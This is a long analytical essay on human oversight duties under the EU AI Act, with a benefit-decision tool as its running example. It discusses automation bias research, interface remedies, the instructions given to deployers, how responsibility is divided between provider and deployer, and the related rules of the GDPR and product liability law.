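Article 14(5) has a special rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

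The two-person requirement has a wide exception. It doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty. The exception has to come from a law, so a police force can't decide for itself that the rule is too burdensome. It removes only the second verifier, and the rest of Article 14 still applies.

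The value of the rule depends on whether the second person is independent of the first. Recital 73 of the Act allows both to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. EDPS distinguishes between sequential review, in which the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it, and parallel review, in which both decide without knowing the other's answer. Parallel review removes the influence of the first judgement. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) suggests parallel review but doesn't clearly rule out sequential review. The draft has clauses on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms" and on technically preventing the use of identifications that nobody has reviewed. A provider could meet both aims by hiding the first person's answer from the second and locking the result until both have answered.

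Even reviewers who never speak to each other can make the same mistake, because they are looking at the same two photos. Suppose the software returns 100 false matches, and 20 of them are such close lookalikes that anybody would confirm them. Each reviewer also wrongly confirms one in ten of the other 80. One reviewer alone would confirm 28 false matches. Two reviewers would both confirm all 20 lookalikes and, on average, about one of the others, so about 21 false matches would get past both. If the second reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, only about 8 would.

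Facial recognition software finds people who look alike, so a third reviewer would hardly help, but a phone call to check where the matched person was that day might. Providers should therefore ask the second reviewer for evidence that doesn't come from the face, at least before an arrest.

### The case against relying on oversight

Some critics think better design can't make human oversight an effective safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. He found they had little basis in evidence, because most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect. London police, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the risk scores they receive, but they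 typically make worse decisions when they do, for instance by detaining defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

Green's second objection is that the policies make flawed systems look safe. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing provided they kept their discretion, and upheld one man's sentence because it would have been the same without the score. Green calls this circular, because the score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm only if people frequently overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

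Having a human overseer also changes who gets blamed. After Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on a false match, the police chief and representatives of the three companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though by Green's account he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives did investigate badly, but they hadn't chosen the software.

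Madeleine Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. The human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EDPS similarly criticizes the label "pilot error", which can hide poor training, bad interfaces and pressure from the company. When a controller misses an alert, EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage.

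Both Green and EDPS cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her objection is that organisations automate a job because the machine does it better, then ask the person it outperformed to check its work. This seems too strong for the benefit tool. A caseworker who is no better than the tool overall can still check its work if she has information it lacks, and she can often get that information by ringing the applicant to ask about the payslip.

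Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators in some studies did catch automated errors, and that the useful question is when oversight works. They give four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning she can change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it. She also needs self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk. The Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides lacked causal power, and the Robodebt staff lacked fitting intentions. The conditions are good for diagnosing a failure, but Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough, so a provider still has to test whether the oversight works.

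Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the critics' premise that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. He borrows from the theory of democracy, in which people can trust institutions because the rules assume that officials may fail. EDPS lists his six principles:

- Organisations justify in writing why they use the system.
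- Overseers serve for limited periods or rotate.
- Several people or bodies share the decisions.
- Each body has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge the oversight in court.
- Organisations publish how the oversight works, including the results of tests.

Some of these principles have drawbacks. Rotation, for example, removes people just as they have learned where the tool goes wrong, so it suits auditors and review panels better than caseworkers. Most of the principles apply more to the authority than to the provider, and Article 14 imposes none of them directly.

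The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green wants agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. He doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. His demand for evidence fits well with Laux's call for published tests. Public approval goes beyond what Article 14 requires, and Green would want it even if oversight worked perfectly, since accurate corrections can't justify a system that is unjust in itself.

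The evidence supports the critics' view that having a human in the process doesn't make a system acceptable. Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. But the caseworkers in the provider's test did stop 40% of the wrong refusals. A provider should credit human oversight in its risk file with the effect it has measured, and only for the conditions it tested.

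Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who has causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible, and that effective oversight requires both this responsibility and good intentions. A well-meaning caseworker who has 6 minutes for a 20-minute file can't know enough to be an effective overseer, and by the same reasoning she isn't to blame when a wrong refusal gets through. The responsibility lies mainly with whoever set the budget at 200 hours, and with the provider if it knew the figure and sold the tool anyway.

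## Reducing over-reliance through interface, workflow and training

In the provider's test, caseworkers accepted 60% of the benefit tool's wrong refusals. Under Article 9(5), the provider should try to lower that figure first through design, then safeguards, and only then information and training. A screen that hides the recommendation until the caseworker has decided could count as design or as a safeguard. Which category it falls under hardly matters, as long as the provider doesn't rely on a warning alone.

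The European Commission's text of the article also requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect from the deployer, and the likely context of use. A measure that works for rested specialists may fail for staff in a benefits office with a quota and high turnover.

### Why a warning comes last

A warning doesn't remove a wrong recommendation from the screen. It helps only if the caseworker reads it, believes it and remembers it when the tool wrongly recommends a refusal. A general warning such as "This tool can make mistakes" also doesn't identify which refusals are wrong.

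Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read feedback under ChatGPT's name with arguments for the other diagnosis. Those who saw the notice changed their answer in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't. The title is slightly too strong, though, because the students gave the advice only about half the weight that participants in earlier experiments gave to advice, so there was little over-reliance for a warning to reduce.

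Other evidence on warnings is mixed. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment discriminated despite an explicit warning, while people in another experiment became less likely to adopt an AI's bias after hearing that it could make mistakes. A June 2026 research review found that warning labels on chatbots may be a weak safeguard, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026). The provider should include a warning because it takes little effort to add, but should not rely on any effect that the provider hasn't measured.

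### Giving less wrong advice

The most direct remedy is a tool that makes fewer mistakes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food assistance but don't decide claims. They answered 45 difficult questions about the rules. Those who worked alone got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%. Caseworkers got 57% right with the least accurate chatbots (up to 73% accurate) and 76% right with the most accurate (at least 96%).

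The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, and they agreed with its suggestions about equally often regardless of its quality. A provider therefore can't expect users to compensate for a poor model by trusting it less.

**Withholding doubtful advice.** If the provider can't make the tool more accurate, it can have the tool give no recommendation where it is likely to be wrong. The Los Angeles results suggest when this is worthwhile. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those working alone got 38% right. A right suggestion raised accuracy by about 35 points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 18. If p is the probability that a suggestion is wrong, people do better without it when:

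18 × p > 35 × (1 − p), or p > 66%

The threshold is this high because the questions were so hard that even unreliable help was useful. On the few easy ones, caseworkers got at least 75% right on their own, so a right suggestion could add at most 25 points. A wrong one cut their accuracy by about two-thirds, or at least 50 points. For these questions, withholding suggestions is better if more than a third of them are wrong, and possibly at a much lower rate. The provider therefore needs to know both how often the tool is wrong and how well people decide without it. It should also set a lower threshold for refusals than this calculation gives, because a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong grant.

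*From model failure to system harm* cites some direct evidence for withholding advice, a strategy that reduced automation bias by suppressing some of an AI's recommendations. But withholding advice may also change how people treat the advice that remains. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 online participants a series of eight financial decisions. Some received AI advice on all eight. Others read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, then received no advice on two of the earlier decisions.

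On the last two decisions, everyone got advice. People who considered themselves financial experts accepted it 53.3% of the time if the AI had withheld advice earlier, compared with 38.2% if it hadn't. Among the rest, acceptance was lower if the AI had withheld advice (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but the difference could be chance. The advice was always right, so the experiment can't show whether withholding it helps people catch errors. Withholding the benefit tool's advice on some cases might also make experienced caseworkers more willing to accept its wrong refusals on others.

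Take the earlier example in which the tool flags 300 refusals as doubtful and 120 of them are wrong. If it makes no recommendation on the 300, caseworkers wrongly refuse 25% of the entitled applicants among them, as they did before the authority had the tool. They still accept 60% of the 80 wrong refusals among the other 1,700:

120 × 0.25 + 80 × 0.6 = 30 + 48 = 78

Wrongful refusals fall from 120 to 78. The estimate of 78 is probably optimistic, because files that are hard for the tool may also be hard for people, and caseworkers may trust the remaining recommendations more. If they accepted 70% of the remaining wrong refusals, the total would be 86.

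Caseworkers shouldn't see the tool's answer on files where it has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people helped answer questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Splitting each question into smaller ones, without showing the model's answers, avoided this imbalance. But when the model was right, people given the smaller questions scored 25 points lower than those who saw its answers.

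The provider should withhold some doubtful grants as well. Otherwise caseworkers will soon learn that a missing recommendation means "probably refuse".

**Letting the tool decide some cases.** If the authority paid the 8,000 recommended grants automatically, caseworkers would save about 667 hours a year at five minutes per application, which is the time they need to read all 2,000 refusals properly. No entitled applicant would lose money, but the authority would pay some people who don't qualify and who might later have to repay the money. The provider would also have to redo its risk analysis, because the tool's intended purpose is currently to advise a caseworker who decides every application.

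### Showing confidence, reasons and sources

The EDPS recommends that decision-support systems show confidence scores, which should direct people's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, and planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, both based on the average of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

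The trial doesn't show which of the two aids helped. The average over all six cases could also hide harm if a red light led doctors to reject sound advice. Because the ratings came from other models, the result may not apply to a tool that reports its own confidence. The provider can easily check whether the tool's confidence is informative before building a display. If the benefit tool reports the same confidence for its 200 wrong refusals as for its 1,800 right ones, no one can use that confidence to tell them apart, and a green light would probably make a wrong refusal more persuasive.

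Explanations should let people check an AI's reasoning and find flaws, but Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 real cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer as a plain diagnosis, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possibilities. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those with the plain diagnosis.

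Spitzer and colleagues' figures offer little support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version in 30.4% of cases and the plain one in 30.6%. The reasoning seems protective only when compared with the ranked list, whose top answer they followed in 80% of such cases. Even that comparison is unreliable, because GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong, depending on the format. Radiologists also accepted 94% of correct diagnoses that came with faulty step-by-step reasoning, so they may not have been checking the reasoning closely.

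Links to sources can both help and mislead. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. But those who started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's right one in 76.9% of cases when a source seemed to support it, compared with 34% when none did. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier study in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made people less likely to accept wrong ones. It also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if they were easy to understand.

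That suggests testing whether each reason shown beside the benefit tool's score makes the recommendation quicker to check. "Income above the limit: see payslip, page 4" does, while "Unfavourable financial profile" only makes the recommendation sound more convincing.

### Deciding first, and other ways to make people think

A caseworker who makes her own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation can compare the two. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this order on 70 American doctors with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% if they saw the analysis first. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But doctors who saw the AI's analysis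 first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9%.

This result is weak evidence against deciding first. The AI alone scored higher than either group did with its help, and the researchers planted no errors, so doctors generally gained by letting it influence them. But a caseworker would do better to resist the AI when it wrongly recommends a refusal.

The trial does show how the procedure can fail. Six of the 43 doctors who had to answer first didn't always follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answer. Excluding those six, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case. The AI's analysis was meant to be independent, but it also seemed to copy the doctors. In a sample of cases where the doctors answered first, the analysis included all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.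 A provider can prevent this by generating the recommendation before the person enters anything, then hiding it until they've answered.

For the benefit tool, the screen would have to hide all 10,000 recommendations, because hiding only the refusals would reveal which ones they were. At 92 seconds each, this would add about 256 hours a year.

Deciding first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement to make people think. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps, which required people to ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or decide before seeing it. These reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) calls this trade-off a central challenge and says that too much disruption can add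 mental strain and reduce performance. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some studies have found that forcing steps can make automation bias worse.

Users find ways around measures meant to reduce over-reliance. A caseworker who has to type a reason for every refusal will soon be pasting the same sentence. It would be better to ask her, before the recommendation appears, for something she can get only from the file, such as the monthly income on the latest payslip. If her figure differs from the tool's, the software could send the file to a colleague. The provider would have to test whether this check works, and could limit it to the types of file where the tool makes most of its mistakes.

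### Practice and accountability

General training in AI doesn't prevent over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did worse when the recommendations were faulty. Practice on cases the tool gets wrong seems more promising. The caseworker decides a set of files that includes wrong recommendations, then learns immediately which ones she missed. If they were mostly from self-employed applicants, she knows where to look in future. The authority can use the forced error mode for this, and AESIA also recommends testing whether people have absorbed their training. Trials of this kind of practice are scarce. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes only a pilot, in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then practised with a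 chatbot. Staff would also need new practice files whenever the provider changed the model.

Some older evidence suggests that accountability can reduce over-reliance. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The manager's ranking instead makes caseworkers answer for disagreeing with the tool. For accountability to help, an authority should recheck a sample of files and discuss the mistakes with the caseworkers concerned. Even then, a nervous caseworker may find it safer to follow the tool, because she can say that the system recommended the refusal.

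### When caution costs too much

A measure that makes people reject more wrong advice can also make them reject more correct advice. Suppose the payslip step lowers the share of wrong refusals that people accept from 60% to 40%, but raises the share of correct refusals that they reject from 5% to 10%.

| | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled applicants refused | 120 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
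| Applicants granted a benefit they don't qualify for | 90 of 1,800 | 180 of 1,800 |

Forty more of the people entitled to money get it, and so do 90 more who aren't entitled to it. The authority may well accept this, but the provider should show it both figures before the sale. If a finance director discovers the extra grants later, they may press caseworkers to stop overriding the tool, which would undo the improvement.

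Rejecting good advice can also hurt the people the system should help. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when every chatbot suggestion was correct. With real clients, some would have received wrong guidance that the chatbot could have prevented.

### Blocking two deliberate misuses

None of these measures would stop a manager who wants to rank staff, or an authority that decides to run the tool on existing recipients. The EDPS says that making operators aware of a system's limits isn't enough and that systems should also have safeguards against operating beyond their intended function. The order of measures in Article 9(5) applies to these misuses too.

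| | Ranking caseworkers by score | Running the tool on existing recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The software stores scores separately from caseworkers' names and has no function for comparing staff | The tool scores one new application at a time and has no batch function |
| Safeguards | Only the analyst who monitors refusals can link scores to names; managers' reports show totals for whole offices | The software checks each applicant against the payment list and stops after 100 applications a day |
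| Information | The instructions prohibit using scores to assess staff | The instructions say that nobody has tested the tool on existing recipients |
| Likely workaround | The manager keeps a private tally of overrides | The authority removes the payment list from the check |

The provider can't delete the scores to prevent the ranking, because Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep logs. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another. They interact here because the log that helps an analyst find wrong refusals also contains what the manager needs for the ranking. Restricting access is a reasonable compromise, but it won't work in an office with only two caseworkers, because the office total reveals a lot about each of them.

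The daily limit of 100 scores makes mass screening impractical even if the payment-list check fails. Scoring 50,000 existing recipients would take 500 working days, or about two years. The authority receives about 40 applications per working day, so the limit leaves room for busy periods.

Blocks can also catch people they shouldn't, such as someone whose benefit ended last month and who applies again while still on the payment list. The software should send that application to a caseworker without a recommendation, so that the block doesn't itself deny anyone the benefit. A determined authority could probably get around all of these limits, but it would have to do so knowingly, and the logs could show it.

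### Which remedies have support

Research on measures to improve reliance has produced conflicting results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices as participants, and classified the effects of their interventions as positive in seven, negative in five and absent or unclear in six.

Combining a person with an AI system doesn't guarantee a better result. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed 106 experiments together and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Meta-analyses from 2026 look more encouraging for medicine. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with language models outperform doctors alone on several diagnostic measures, although the effects vary and publication bias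 is a substantial risk. But that is an easier test, because it leaves out the model working alone, which might have done better still.

For caseworkers, improving the tool's accuracy has the best support. For doctors, one trial supports showing a rating from independent models. Withholding doubtful recommendations is promising, but it is unknown how this affects experienced staff when they then see a wrong one. Forcing steps can reduce over-reliance, but they take time and much of the evidence comes from laypeople. Step-by-step explanations improved radiologists' overall accuracy but did not make them noticeably better at resisting wrong advice. General warnings and AI courses are easy to provide but are the weakest basis for claiming that people will catch errors.

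The benefit tool's provider should therefore start with the 300 doubtful files and repeat its test with the recommendations withheld. If wrongful refusals stay well above the 78 it calculated, it can try the payslip step on self-employed applicants before asking caseworkers to decide every application first.

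## Informing deployers and dividing responsibility

The provider of the benefit tool writes the instructions for use, and Article 26 obliges the authority to follow them. The provider can therefore use them to specify how long a review should take, even though it can't hire caseworkers, set their quota or stop a manager from punishing overrides. An authority that allows 6 minutes for each recommended refusal is probably breaking the law if the instructions specify 20, but it can still claim to comply if they only tell staff to take care.

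### What Article 13 requires

Instructions for use must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and deployers must be able to understand them. Four of the required items matter most here:

- the intended purpose;
- the system's accuracy, where appropriate for particular groups, and anything likely to reduce it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
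- the human oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output.

The article doesn't expressly require the provider to report how well people catch the system's errors. A provider could state that 90% of recommended refusals are right and leave out that caseworkers accepted 60% of the wrong ones. The better reading is that the instructions should include the 60% figure too, because caseworkers' acceptance of wrong refusals is a known circumstance that may lead to a risk.

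Being "concise" conflicts with being "complete". If a provider prints its whole misuse list, the entries that matter will be hard to find, so the provider should start with the misuses the authority can prevent and put the rest in an annex.

### A useless instruction and a usable one

| Subject | Useless | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Checking refusals | "Users should exercise appropriate human oversight." | "Before confirming a refusal, the caseworker reads the file and compares the income with the latest payslip or invoices. Allow 20 minutes per refusal, or about 667 hours a year for 2,000. Do not send a refusal that nobody has checked." |
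| Automation bias | "Be aware of automation bias." | "In our test, caseworkers accepted 60% of wrong refusals. Have new staff practise on the training files and show them which errors they missed." |
| Limits | "Accuracy may vary." | "About one recommended refusal in ten is wrong. Take particular care with self-employed applicants. The tool does not look for emergency payments." |
| Overrides | "The final decision rests with the user." | "Caseworkers may grant the benefit against the recommendation without a supervisor's approval." |
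| Judging staff | "Use only for the intended purpose." | "Do not use scores or numbers of overrides to assess staff. Caseworkers who fear a low ranking will stop correcting the tool." |

An inspector can compare the usable version with staff rosters and logs. It also gives a reason for the ban on ranking, which may persuade a manager who would ignore a bare prohibition. If the provider redesigns the screen and repeats its test, it has to update the 60% figure.

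Article 13 is about informing the deployer, so the instructions may reach the purchasing department but not the caseworkers who use the system. The provider should also show the instructions meant for caseworkers on the system's screen.

A provider can also demand too much in its instructions. If it required caseworkers to recalculate every score by hand, knowing that nobody would, the requirement would let it blame the caseworkers but wouldn't protect any applicants. Skipping the step would itself be a foreseeable misuse that the provider has to address under Article 9.

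### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A caseworker whose manager forbids her to override the system lacks that authority, even if her job description grants it. The required support arguably includes enough time to carry out the oversight.

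Article 26(3) preserves the authority's freedom to organise its resources for the purpose of implementing the provider's oversight measures. The authority can choose who checks the refusals and when, but it can't sensibly use that freedom to justify providing too few hours for the checks.

As a public body, the authority must also check that the tool is in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and may not use it if it isn't. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their cases. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work, so a manager who secretly uses the tool to rank caseworkers breaches that duty as well as the instructions.

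Article 27 requires the authority to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Much of this assessment depends on the provider. Under the amended text, copied in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the authority must take the provider's information into account when it describes the risks and explain how it will carry out the oversight measures in the instructions. It must then notify the national market surveillance authority of the results. In similar cases it may rely on an assessment by the provider, which is risky if the provider assumed 20 minutes per file and the office allows 6.

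### When the provider can leave a measure to the deployer

Under Article 14(3)(b), the provider must identify the deployer's oversight measures before the sale, and the measures must be appropriate for the deployer to carry out. A provider that waits for complaints before recommending more staff does not meet the first condition. A provider would fail the second if it required an independent second review from an office with two caseworkers, one of whom is often away. AESIA expects the provider to supply governance guides, which the deployer then adapts to its own organisation.

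The Act requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures needed. For each measure it leaves to the authority, the provider should record:

- why it can't build the measure into the tool;
- what staff, hours and skills the measure takes;
- what effect it measured, and under what conditions;
- what is likely to happen if the authority doesn't carry it out.

The entry for the 20 minutes has only three points: software can't create staff time, the work takes 667 hours a year, and the test result holds only at about that pace. The provider should then ask the authority in writing whether it has those hours. If it has only 200, the provider can no longer count the measure as a working safeguard in its risk file.

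### The problem with a duty to enable awareness

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the design, the screen and the instructions, but tiredness, workload, training and the social environment also contribute, and the deployer has far more influence over these. Yet Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, never mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the two articles together, so that deployers must also enable awareness wherever they control a cause. They call this reading plausible, but a court might not adopt it.

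They next question whether awareness is enough. A provider could treat the duty as a matter of notification and add a paragraph on bias to the manual. A literal reading also leaves out some useful measures, such as a lighter workload, which would reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. They reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to check whether the measures work. The weak results for general warnings support this view. They also warn that a provider that fears a fine has an incentive to make overseers distrust everything, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

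Finally, a breach is hard to prove. One wrong approval doesn't show automation bias, since the caseworker may have misread a payslip. Showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-enacting an office's work as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the information given to overseers and the time stamps on their decisions.

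People may disagree about the right answer. Suppose a provider of hiring software treats a selection as unfair if women's success rate is below 80% of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, women's rate is 75% of men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge it fair, and a court applying discrimination law may use neither party's standard.

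Proof seems to be less of a problem for a regulator than for an applicant who sues over a single refusal, because the regulator doesn't have to show that a particular caseworker was biased. Under Article 16, a provider must demonstrate that its system complies if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulator can ask how the provider knows that the oversight works, and a provider whose only evidence is a paragraph in the manual will struggle to answer.

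Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with that research. Laux and Ruschemeier chose standards because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Lawmakers amended it a year later but did not change Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that providers who claim the Article 6(3) exception from the high-risk category should first have to check their safeguards against automation bias, because Article 14 does not apply to systems outside that category.

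The alternative is to leave psychology out of the law and regulate design and process, for example by requiring a minimum time per file and a record of each check. Inspectors could verify compliance without knowing what anyone was thinking. Research on automation bias is also a weak basis for a legal duty because its findings conflict, so two providers could follow it conscientiously and do opposite things. But process rules can fail too, since a caseworker can leave a file open for 20 minutes without reading it.

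A duty to test each system would avoid much of this. A provider can find out that caseworkers accept 60% of wrong refusals without a theory of why they do. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a possible "gold standard" but expected lawmakers and standards bodies to have little interest in it. They may have been slightly too pessimistic, since the draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias. Their case for binding deployers still holds, because results from a test that gives caseworkers 20 minutes per file don't apply to an office that allows 6.

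### When human review is real enough for data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and laws that contain adequate safeguards. Whether the benefit tool falls under the prohibition depends on what the caseworkers do, because a caseworker who approves every refusal without reading it adds very little to the decision.

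In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender's final decision rests decisively on it, even if a person at the lender can decide differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an authority could meet all the oversight duties in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

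Frequent agreement with the tool doesn't show whether caseworkers make the decisions themselves, because 90% of its recommended refusals are right. A note that the caseworker rang the applicant about a missing invoice is much better evidence that they did. Outsiders can rarely prove who made a decision, so the authority should keep such evidence. If its caseworkers only confirm the tool's output and no exception applies, applicants could challenge even the correct refusals.

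### When a deployer becomes the provider

Suppose an employer uses a general chatbot to sort 300 job applications. The chatbot isn't a high-risk system, but sorting job applicants is a high-risk use under Annex III. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The employer probably only wanted to save time, but it now needs a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, among other things.

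An employer most clearly changes the chatbot's purpose when it writes standing instructions for it and makes it part of the hiring procedure. It is less clear whether a recruiter who pastes in a few CVs has changed the purpose or merely misused the chatbot. A court would more likely look at the actual use than apply the strict definition, under which the intended purpose is whatever the original provider specified. The recruiter hasn't altered that, and on such a strict reading the rule would hardly ever apply to deployers.

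The chatbot's maker stops being the provider of that system but normally has to help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendment, in the text published by the Council of the EU, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so makers of general chatbots have a strong incentive to put this in their terms. The employer would then have all the provider's duties but few of the documents needed to meet them, and would do better to buy a tool built for recruitment. However, if the maker advertises the chatbot for screening CVs, recruitment is part of the chatbot's intended purpose, and the maker should have treated it as high-risk from the start.

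Under Article 25, using an ordinary chatbot for a high-risk purpose can have heavier legal consequences than using a high-risk tool for a second high-risk purpose. The benefit tool is already high-risk, so point (c) doesn't apply, and the authority becomes the provider only if it puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it. A substantial modification has to involve a change to the system, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An authority that removes the payment-list check to score 50,000 existing recipients has probably made a substantial modification. A manager who ranks caseworkers using scores from the database hasn't changed the tool, so the authority remains a deployer that has broken the instructions.

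### Whether a warning protects the provider from liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault and brings AI and other software into scope, as Covington (2025) explains. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. The preamble extends this to misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, which is similar to how over-reliance happens.

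Courts take a provider's instructions into account, but under the preamble a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If an insulin pump's screen leads nurses to confirm overdoses, its maker can't escape liability by printing "always check the dose". The nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker may recover part of it from the hospital.

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that member states may depart from this defence. The defence would rarely help with over-reliance, because the problem is well known.

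The directive will probably not help a refused applicant because it covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not the loss of a benefit on its own. She would have to appeal or sue the authority under national law. Separate AI liability rules might one day cover more, but EU lawmakers are split over bringing them back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

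Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and several will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Sweden's law would apply only from 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

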